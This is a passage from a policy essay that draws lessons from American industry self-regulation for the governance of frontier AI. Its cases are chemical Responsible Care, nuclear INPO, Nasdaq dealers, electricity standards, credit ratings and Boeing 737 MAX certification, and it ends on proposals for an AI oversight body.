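The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey affects Louisiana only through membership. That assumption would fail if Dow developed cleaner technology in New Jersey and used it everywhere, which would make the programme look better than it was. It would also fail if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana to escape the pressure, which would make the programme look worse. The second possibility is more troubling because it could produce the result the study found.

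The estimated effect also changed between versions. The earlier version, with a slightly smaller sample, generally found no reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7–9% in some models. The published version puts that increase at 15.1%. Two research teams using different methods both found no benefit, so the evidence that the early programme failed to reduce members' pollution is fairly strong, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

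### Fewer accidents, and little from certification

The same two economists found the opposite effect on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. It used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument, on the reasoning that this pressure would push a company to join without directly affecting its accident rate.

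A second method, which matches members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% on the same baseline. Matching can't account for unobserved differences. But the instrument has a weakness too, because pressure over pollution might lead a company to replace old equipment, which could reduce accidents whether or not it joined. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though both methods point to fewer accidents.

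Even by the smaller estimate, the savings would be $180 million a year, or about 4–6% of the industry's annual accident losses. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* puts those losses at $3 billion to $5 billion.

A likely explanation for the difference is that accidents cost the company itself money. An explosion destroys equipment, halts production and gets into the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions and may never learn the source. A programme that spreads good practice without enforcing it would then help most where companies already wanted to improve. Neither study tests this explanation directly. However, both kinds of harm fell under the same programme, with the same number of members, shared reputation and weak penalties, so none of these can explain the difference.

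The association reformed Responsible Care in 2002. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members had to get their management systems certified by independent auditors and renew the certification every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013).

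Outside audits, which critics of self-regulation often recommend, had no measurable effect in two studies of the chemical industry's voluntary program. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Both studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the program added outside audits, and both checked whether selection into the program could explain the result.

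The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals. By 2002 the law also covered about 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification had less to add. These studies are therefore good evidence against expecting much from audits of paperwork, but they provide little evidence about audits that measure results and carry penalties.

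### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to following strict rules from a government regulator. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study based on more than a hundred interviews, presents INPO as a powerful force behind a transformation in nuclear safety. The title refers to the fact that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

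The Oil Spill Commission described how the system worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks on its report. It watched people work, including operators handling simulated emergencies, and avoided checklists so that plants would not settle for ticking boxes.

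INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The others could question the plan for improving the plant, and they often offered to lend staff. At dinner afterwards, before a larger audience, INPO named only the plants that had received a 1.

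This gave chief executives a strong reason to pay attention. Michael Morris, whose company owned the Cook nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at Cook but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

Executives in both industries faced their peers at meetings, but chemical companies had assessed their own performance, while nuclear executives had to answer for grades that others had given after weeks of inspection. An independent assessment makes it much easier to challenge a competitor's performance.

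Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to earn good grades. The industry's mutual insurer could read the grades at INPO's office, but not copy them, and it charged better-rated plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO, which none had tried to do, would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

INPO could also afford good inspectors. It matched industry salaries, which government inspectorates often can't do. The utilities funded its budget, which was $99 million in 2010, according to how many reactors they owned.

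The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to close, backed the oversight of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with its own authority. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends and told it about serious problems at particular plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO had revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC only twice when they wrote. The NRC carried out its own inspections and, in one of those two cases, ordered a shutdown.

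### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of the system was at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. The *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by the local activist group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that in December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and said the problems were longstanding. A year later INPO listed 431 shortcomings. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

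The government regulator, the NRC, was less consistent than INPO and seems to have understood the plant's problems later and less well. An NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, but the agency charged no violation. In June 1986 the NRC fined the utility $200,000 over another matter, yet its annual report that month praised the plant's "well qualified individuals" and their attitude to safety.

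INPO could not make the company fix them, though. The NRC shut Peach Bottom on March 31, 1987, 27 months after INPO's first warning. The Oil Spill Commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the shutdown came after control room operators had repeatedly been caught sleeping. Both accounts could be true, but the NRC would presumably have acted sooner if INPO's warnings had been enough to prompt a shutdown.

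The utility had reorganised its management a few months before the shutdown, partly in response to INPO's criticism. Philadelphia Electric later conceded that the reorganisation had not worked. After the shutdown it submitted another plan, and in January 1988 Pate wrote that the new organisation kept the same ineffective managers in key positions. The company's president resigned in February and its chairman retired in April. The NRC did not approve a restart until April 1989. A company spokesman estimated that the closure had cost the utility about $300 million by then.

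The Oil Spill Commission reasonably treats the executives' departure as the moment when INPO proved its power, but INPO's criticism succeeded only once the plant was closed and losing millions of dollars a month. According to Three Mile Island Alert, the president also resigned after INPO's report had become public. It is therefore hard to tell how much the executives feared their peers rather than the regulator, their shareholders and the press.

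Some critics doubt that the NRC was a dependable backstop in general. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accused the agency of giving in to industry pressure and leaving safety problems unresolved. Its title comes from a remark by an NRC official in 1987, the year of the Peach Bottom shutdown.

### What INPO's secrecy gained and cost

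INPO shows a plant's assessment only to utility chief executives and site managers. The exceptions are the insurer's visits and INPO's warnings to the NRC. INPO shares useful lessons with the rest of the industry on a private website after removing the plant's name. Utilities say this privacy makes plant staff more open about their mistakes, which helps other plants avoid them.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to the consumer organisation Public Citizen, challenged this secrecy by suing the NRC for INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants. INPO had given the reports to the agency voluntarily, on condition that it keep them private. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold them. It held that commercial information a company provides voluntarily is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act if the company would not customarily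 release it to the public. Information that the government compels companies to provide had to meet a stricter test to be exempt.

The group argued that an agency and an industry could now hide information by agreeing that the industry would provide it voluntarily, even when the agency had the power to demand it. The court replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public. This is a defensible reading of the statute, but it still allows a regulator that wants a quiet relationship with its industry to accept documents voluntarily provided and keep them from everyone else.

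Peach Bottom shows how confidential industry oversight can leave the public uninformed about safety concerns. INPO had serious concerns about the plant from 1984, while an official report available to nearby residents praised its staff. Even after the shutdown, the governor of Pennsylvania spent months asking the utility, Philadelphia Electric, for information, then ordered both the company and INPO to release their files. Philadelphia Electric appealed. The state did not reach an agreement giving it access to confidential material until February 1989, two months before the NRC approved the restart.

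The benefit is harder to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that candid reports prevented. But INPO's practice suggests that candour doesn't require complete secrecy. Utilities kept cooperating even though the insurer used the grades to set premiums and a bad assessment could reach the NRC or lead to an executive losing his job. In aviation, anonymous versions of confidential safety reports are also published.

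Utilities might stop being frank with inspectors if INPO published everything, since they would probably contest a public grade as they contest a fine. But the case for secrecy is much stronger for interviews and staff names than for the grade itself. INPO could publish a low grade after giving the plant about a year to improve. Under that rule, people living near Peach Bottom would have learned of the problem well before March 1987, and the operators who spoke to inspectors would have kept their privacy.

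### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but a rupture would have caused a serious loss of cooling water.

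The corrosion had gone on for years. INPO inspected plants regularly in that period, so its teams had probably visited while the damage was growing, but no one stopped it in time. The NRC also missed it. The agency had wanted plants of this type to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002.

This seriously weakens the argument that peer inspectors and a regulator will catch each other's mistakes. Both can miss the same problem, especially if they rely on the operator's account of its own equipment. Inspectors from other utilities bring expertise, but they may also share the industry's assumptions about which leaks are harmless. Outsiders can't easily find out how INPO had rated the plant, because INPO doesn't publish its grades.

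One near-disaster isn't enough to judge INPO's overall effect on safety. Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and that by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Utility executives give INPO much of the credit. But the NRC also changed its rules in those years, operators gained experience, and more reliable plants earn more money.

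Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no comparison group and can't separate these causes as they did for chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make the same point about concentrated industries. INPO's good reputation therefore rests on trends, case histories and testimony from people in the industry, a lower standard of proof than researchers applied to Responsible Care.

### Why the two schemes may have turned out differently

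The table compares the original Responsible Care programme with INPO as it worked in 2010.

| | Responsible Care before its reform | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 130 members in 1990, out of about 1,500 chemical companies | All 26 nuclear utilities |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes |
| Who judged performance | Each company judged itself | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities |
| Penalties | Expulsion, apparently never used | Criticism from fellow executives, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance |
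| Public backing | No regulator enforced the codes | The NRC could shut a plant |
| Evidence of results | Controlled studies: no benefit for pollution, fewer accidents | Long-term trends and case histories |

A shared reputation is clearly not enough. It led chemical companies to create a programme, but members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. King and Lenox explain that companies can protect their reputation by changing what people think of them without changing what they do. Adding auditors was not enough either, at least when they checked management systems.

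The case for real penalties is good but less certain, because no one has added them to a scheme like Responsible Care and measured the effect. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the verdict. Peach Bottom fits this well, since expert criticism achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. King later made a similar point in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, saying that effective programmes share coercion by outsiders, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules.

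A coal ash spill in 2008 offers some further evidence. Electric utilities had opposed regulation of the toxic ash and adopted a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating it. Then a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. One spill can't prove much, but it suggests that a company's nuclear record depends on more than how careful its managers are, since the same company can manage one hazard under close inspection and another with much less scrutiny.

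Having few companies and limited competition may have helped the nuclear power industry police itself. With only 26 utilities, all the chief executives could meet in one room, and a poor performer would be noticed. Regulation also protected utilities from some competition, a difference from the chemical industry that Rees noted, according to King and Lenox. A company that can pass safety costs on to its customers has less reason to skimp on safety. Both explanations are plausible but remain conjecture, because the two industries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much either one mattered.

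## How regulators came to rely on private rules and private judgements

The NRC kept its own rules and inspectors alongside INPO's, so a plant that did well in INPO's peer reviews still had to satisfy the government. Other American regulators have relied on industry more heavily. Some made industry-written rules legally binding and punished companies that broke them. Others wrote the rules themselves but accepted a private party's finding that a company or product met them.

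California relies on both private rules and private judgements in regulating AI. SB 53 makes developers' own frameworks enforceable and mostly lets developers judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. The history of regulators adopting private rules is clearest in securities and electricity, and the history of their accepting private judgements is clearest in credit ratings and aircraft certification.

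### The dealers' association and the missing eighths

Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 to regulate over-the-counter trading, in which dealers trade shares directly with each other and with customers instead of on an exchange. The Act let dealers form an association to write and enforce rules for its members, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dealers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) a year later.

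In a 1996 report on the association, the SEC explained that governments had found the arrangement attractive because dealers understood their own business and could respond to problems quickly, the association added to the government's limited resources, and it could hold members to ethical standards above the legal minimum. The number of firms was also a reason. In its annual report for the same year, the SEC (1996) counted about 8,500 brokers and dealers, with more than 530,000 sales representatives.

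The SEC could inspect the association and had to approve its rules. But before 1975 the SEC had few ways to punish the association for failing at its job. It could cancel the association's registration, which would have left nobody to do the work, or write rules of its own. The SEC seldom acted against any self-regulatory body in those years.

In 1971 NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic stock market that it owned and policed. Dealers called market makers quoted two prices for each share, a bid at which they would buy and a higher asking price at which they would sell. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. A Federal Register notice of the Justice Department's 1996 antitrust case describes an unwritten convention that any dealer whose two prices were at least 75 cents apart quoted only in even eighths (quarters of a dollar).

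If every dealer in a stock followed the convention, the gap between the best bid and the best asking price would be at least 25 cents, when it might have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would have lost at least $250 instead of $125. According to the SEC, other dealers sometimes harassed those who offered better prices.

NASD knew about this by 1990. At a meeting of its trading committee that June, one member called the convention an "ethic" of the market, and others said a dealer who narrowed the gap could expect calls asking why. The committee decided the matter was internal and that a traders' trade association should deal with it. Two years later, a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to management and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price, but NASD still did not investigate.

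Two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed the practice in 1994 when they found almost no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Within days of the first newspaper reports, dealers in several large stocks began using odd eighths, and the gap between their buying and selling prices shrank sharply. That is hard to explain if the wide gaps had reflected the real cost of trading. NASD publicly denied wrongdoing and commissioned research to discredit the study. Under one contract with an outside economist, it could stop publication by paying $1,000.

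The SEC's investigators then reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls between traders, which NASD had not done. The SEC found that NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal law. NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, and promised to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The SEC conceded that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

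Most of this was a failure to judge members' conduct rather than to write rules. No NASD rule required dealers to quote prices in even eighths, and NASD did not enforce several rules that would have helped customers. For example, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late during most of 1994, about 40 times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. Committees made up largely of member firms decided which disciplinary cases NASD's staff could bring, and then judged those cases.

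The dealers' influence also affected the rules. One NASD rule limited each dealer's price gap to 125% of the average of the three narrowest gaps in that stock. If those three gaps narrowed from 75 cents to 50, the limit for every dealer fell from about 94 cents to about 63. NASD meant the rule to narrow the gaps, but the SEC thought it might have done the opposite, by giving dealers a reason to stop their competitors from narrowing theirs.

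### FINRA and the constitutional challenge

The reforms corrected the association's structure but kept self-regulation, and even the most obvious conflict took a decade to remove. NASD put Nasdaq in a separate subsidiary in 1996, but ten years later the SEC (2006) was still issuing an order to adjust the association's rules to Nasdaq's departure. In 2007 NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers today.

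FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports continuing concern that public governors may develop their own conflicts of interest and shift the board's priorities.

The brokerage Alpine Securities recently challenged FINRA's power to punish. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that in early 2023 FINRA began fast-track proceedings to expel Alpine, after Alpine allegedly violated an earlier order. Alpine argued that the government has given FINRA too much public power if it is private or, alternatively, that FINRA fails to follow the Constitution's rules for appointing officials if it is really part of the government.

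In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision would probably be unconstitutional, but it let the proceedings continue, according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers*. The preliminary ruling rests on the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets a private body help to regulate only if a public authority keeps control. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes the organisation as a private corporation in a "centuries-old tradition" of self-regulation and argues that the doctrine does not apply to it.

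The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 2, 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) points out that this leaves FINRA's structure intact but does not prevent future challenges. The Justice Department had also opposed Alpine's petition, but because it considered this the wrong case for deciding the question, its opposition was only weak support for FINRA. Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reports that on the day of the Court's decision, FINRA proposed giving firms that face certain sanctions more time to seek SEC review.

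The case suggests that Congress can probably let a private regulator write rules and investigate breaches, but a public authority may need a chance to review the regulator's decision before it puts a company out of business. That review would delay the emergency orders for which speed matters most.

### Electricity standards after the 2003 blackout

For decades, American utilities followed reliability standards voluntarily. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, wrote the standards but could not fine anyone for ignoring them.

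On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. The alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had stopped working, so the utility's operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint American and Canadian inquiry found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, and its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

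A bill in the U.S. Congress of 2001–2002 had already proposed letting NERC and others submit existing standards to federal regulators to become binding. Congress acted only after the blackout, when it added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005.

Congress kept the industry as author because utility engineers knew how the grid worked and had already written a large body of standards. The grid also crosses the border, so a body that Canadian authorities could recognise had an advantage over an American agency. But the statute gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the final decision. The approval procedure in the U.S. Code (2014) works as follows:

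1. The industry body that FERC has certified, which is NERC, drafts a standard and files it.
2. FERC asks whether the standard is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.
3. FERC must not defer to the industry about a standard's effect on competition.
4. If FERC approves the standard, it becomes binding. If not, FERC sends it back.

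The third step addresses a weakness that dealers had exploited at Nasdaq. A committee of established companies can write a rule that looks technical but keeps competitors out. Utilities know more than officials about transformers, but that is no reason for officials to defer to them on whether a rule is fair to a rival.

FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself. The industry can draft quickly when a regulator sets a deadline. After gunmen shot up a substation in California in 2013, FERC waited almost a year before ordering NERC to produce a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard six months later.

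In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had filed, making them the first binding ones, and ordered changes to 56 of the 83. This power to withhold approval and order changes is a much stronger check than California has over AI companies' frameworks.

The 2005 law also raised the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day, and the figure has since risen with inflation. Under the procedure FERC describes, a regional body assesses the violation and its risk, then NERC decides on a penalty and submits it to FERC. FERC may approve the penalty, change it, send it back or bring its own case. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

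The system's worst failure came from the lack of a mandatory standard for cold weather. In February 2011, cold weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest. Staff at FERC and NERC investigated and recommended that plants prepare better for winter, but NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later, a worse storm froze many plants and gas supplies in Texas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory standards for cold weather in August 2021, and they took effect in 2023.

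It is hard to know how many lives a standard would have saved, because much of the problem was in the gas supply, which section 215 doesn't cover. But FERC could have ordered NERC to write a standard at any time after 2011. Its power to reject bad rules didn't help, because the industry hadn't proposed any rule.

The arrangement would be hard to reverse because FERC would need to find or build another organisation with the same engineers. FERC also has little reason to try, since it can already fix a bad standard without replacing the organisation that wrote it.

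### Credit ratings in capital rules

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to decide which bonds banks could buy, and in 1975 the SEC made them part of its capital rule for brokers. The rule required a broker to hold enough liquid assets to pay its customers if it failed. When adding up those assets, the broker had to count each bond at less than its market price, but it could deduct less for a highly rated bond.

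The SEC needed some measure of risk but had no staff to analyse thousands of bonds. Brokers could not credibly grade their own holdings. The rating agencies already published grades that investors trusted, and using them cost the government nothing.

The SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a term it did not define. Its staff recognised agencies one at a time by letter, starting with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other financial regulators adopted the term in their own rules. By the 1990s, a few private companies were in effect deciding how much capital much of the financial system had to hold.

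Until about 1970, investors paid the agencies for ratings. After that, the companies issuing the bonds paid, and a company that expected a poor grade could go to another agency. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluations.

Capital rules made a high grade worth more. Under a rule that American bank regulators adopted in 2001, a bank with $100 million of ordinary home mortgages generally needed $4 million of capital. If it held $100 million of mortgage securities with a triple-A rating, the highest grade, it needed $1.6 million, even though the loans behind the securities might be no safer. Banks therefore had a reason to want triple-A mortgage securities whether or not they believed the grade, and issuers had a reason to pay for that grade.

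Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to examine the crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of those rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. A Senate investigation reported the same year that more than 90% of the triple-A ratings given in 2006 and 2007 to subprime mortgage securities, the riskiest kind, had fallen to junk, meaning below investment grade. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the commission's covers all kinds of mortgage securities and counts any downgrade.

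Regulators had little power to prevent this. After the rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001, Congress passed a law in 2006 that let the SEC register and inspect them. But the law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC could examine how an agency handled conflicts of interest but could not tell it that its model of house prices was wrong.

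In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. The SEC took until the end of 2013 to remove ratings from the 1975 capital rule and until 2023 to remove the last of them from its rules on share offerings. Regulators had to devise a replacement for each use. Some replacements rely on a firm's own analysis, which brings back the problem that ratings had solved.

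Another part of Dodd-Frank exposed credit rating agencies to greater legal liability if an issuer quoted their ratings in a prospectus. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, but an SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings, so new public offerings of these securities could not go ahead. The SEC waived its rule the day after the president signed the Act, and later extended the waiver indefinitely. These private companies had become so hard to replace that they could block a reform by declining to take part.

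### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA must certify that a new aircraft design meets federal safety standards, which the FAA itself wrote. For more than 50 years, it has let qualified people in the industry make many of the findings of compliance. Since a reform in 2005, it has authorised companies to run units of employees who do this work. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives and acted on the FAA's behalf, though Boeing paid them.

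The FAA had good reasons to delegate some of its work to manufacturers. It has limited staff, aircraft have become much more complicated, and a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Regulators in other countries also delegate. The FAA intended companies to handle routine, well-understood matters so that its own engineers could concentrate on new or critical ones.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the design passed certification.

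The committee found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The division between routine and critical work had therefore shifted considerably during the project.

In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about bad sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but didn't tell the FAA. In 2013 a representative had agreed with Boeing's plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because emphasising it could have meant more certification work and pilot training. The committee found four instances in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests.

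Companies often had no duty to tell regulators what they knew. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a delay the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to disclose the result and did not do so.

Pressure from employers probably explains some of the silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so keeping more of the work inside the agency would not automatically have produced stricter decisions.

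The FAA could in principle check anything, take back a task, demand data or refuse to certify the aircraft. But it needed to know where to look, and Boeing's presentation of MCAS made the system seem unimportant. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in 2012 that the FAA had not properly trained its engineers to oversee delegated work and that some offices weren't keeping track of companies that did this work badly.

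The committee's conclusion that excessive delegation eroded safety is persuasive for the MAX but less so for delegation in general. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers made most of the findings about their own aircraft. A separate expert committee, which the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes, recommended improving the delegation system rather than abandoning it.

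Before the crashes, political pressure had favoured more delegation. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to delegate fully any functions it had authorised a company to perform, unless an investigation found a safety reason not to. Two years later, a bipartisan House bill proposed tightening the system (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). Congress enacted a related version that December as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

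The Act kept delegation but changed its terms. It requires the FAA to approve individual members of a company's unit, lets those members contact the agency directly, and prohibits the company from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

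These changes deal with most of what went wrong, but an expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against the people acting for the FAA. In 2019, the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and given that work to its own inspectors. It began returning part of the work to Boeing in September 2025. The FAA can take back inspections of finished aircraft much more easily than reviews of new designs, because for those it would need to hire hundreds of specialists whom manufacturers also want.

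### Is it riskier to delegate judgement than rule-writing?

The table sets out the four arrangements at the time they failed.

| | Securities dealers | Electricity | Credit ratings | Aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What industry supplied | Rules, and most of the discipline | Standards | Grades for bonds | Findings that a design met federal standards |
| Why the regulator relied on it | Knowledge, speed, thousands of firms | Engineering knowledge, a shared grid with Canada | A ready-made measure at no cost | Product knowledge, too few staff |
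| What the regulator could check | Rules, members' records, the association itself | Each standard and each penalty | Conflicts of interest, but not methods | Anything it knew to ask about |
| What failed | Enforcement, and some rules | No binding rule for cold weather | Grades for mortgage securities | Disclosure and review of MCAS |
| How hard it was to undo | Reformed, never replaced | Not attempted | Thirteen years to remove from SEC rules | Reformed; some tasks taken back, then partly returned |

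At first sight, accepting private findings looks more dangerous than adopting private rules. Regulators relied on private findings before both the financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Even at Nasdaq, where the industry wrote the rules, most of the damage came from the industry association's judgements about its own members.

A plausible reason is that regulators, competitors, customers and the press can all read a proposed rule before it takes effect. FERC could work through 107 standards in about a year, but no agency could have rechecked 45,000 triple-A ratings. A private finding also depends on facts that the company alone may know, such as how long a test pilot took to respond.

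The Texas blackout is evidence against the claim. More people died in that storm than in either MAX crash, and the regulatory failure was a missing rule. A missing rule can be harder to notice than a bad judgement, because inspectors have no violation to find. It also leaves every company exposed at once, while a mistake in certifying one aircraft affects only that model.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of delegation from those of dependence. In both cases where regulators accepted findings, the people who made them got their income from the company they were judging. INPO's inspectors also judged plants, but no single plant paid their wages. If dependence is the real problem, a regulator could safely accept findings from someone the company neither chooses nor pays. None of the four cases included such a judge, so they don't test this.

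Outside access to evidence also seems to matter. Christie and Schultz caught the Nasdaq dealers because anyone could obtain the quotes. No academic could have done the same for MCAS, since Boeing held the data internally. Delegated judgement is less risky when the evidence behind it is public, or at least available to a regulator without a special request.

The distinction between writing a rule and judging compliance with it is unreliable when the rule is vague. If a rule forbids a spread wider than a certain number of cents, judging compliance takes only arithmetic. But with a threshold as loose as OpenAI's "many hardened" systems, whoever decides whether a model has reached it is also deciding what the rule means. If a government wrote such a threshold into law and let the developer decide whether its model had reached it, the government would also be delegating most of the rule-writing.

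Together, the cases support the narrower claim that delegated judgement is especially risky when the judge depends on the company, the evidence is private and the rule is vague. All three conditions usually hold when developers assess their own frontier models.

### What four chosen cases can't establish

All four cases are American, and three are well known because they went badly, so they can show how reliance on private rules and judgements fails but not how often. A random sample would include many private judgements that caused no scandal, such as those of the laboratories that certify electrical appliances, and many private technical standards that officials adopted without trouble.

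The harms also had other causes. House prices fell across the country, and regulators had allowed banks to borrow heavily regardless of their bonds' ratings. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, and FAA staff might have missed the danger even if they had delegated none of the work. It is impossible to know whether public officials would have made better judgements in either case. Officials also miss things, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse.

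The size of a disaster is also a poor measure of how bad the regulation was. A weak judgement about an airliner can lead to hundreds of deaths, while an equally weak one about share prices costs investors a few cents per share. Any difference in consequences between the two arrangements therefore partly reflects how much harm a mistake can do in aviation and in stockbroking.

A fairer test would compare similar tasks within one agency. The FAA keeps some findings for its own engineers and delegates others, so researchers could compare how often each kind later needed correction, adjusting for the agency's effort to keep the harder ones. They could start with the MAX, where the number of delegated tasks rose from 28 to 79.

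## Who should set the thresholds: the proposed industry body and the arguments

The heads of three leading AI companies have each proposed an oversight body modeled on an existing one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a FINRA for AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an FAA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They disagree mainly about whether the government should have the final say.

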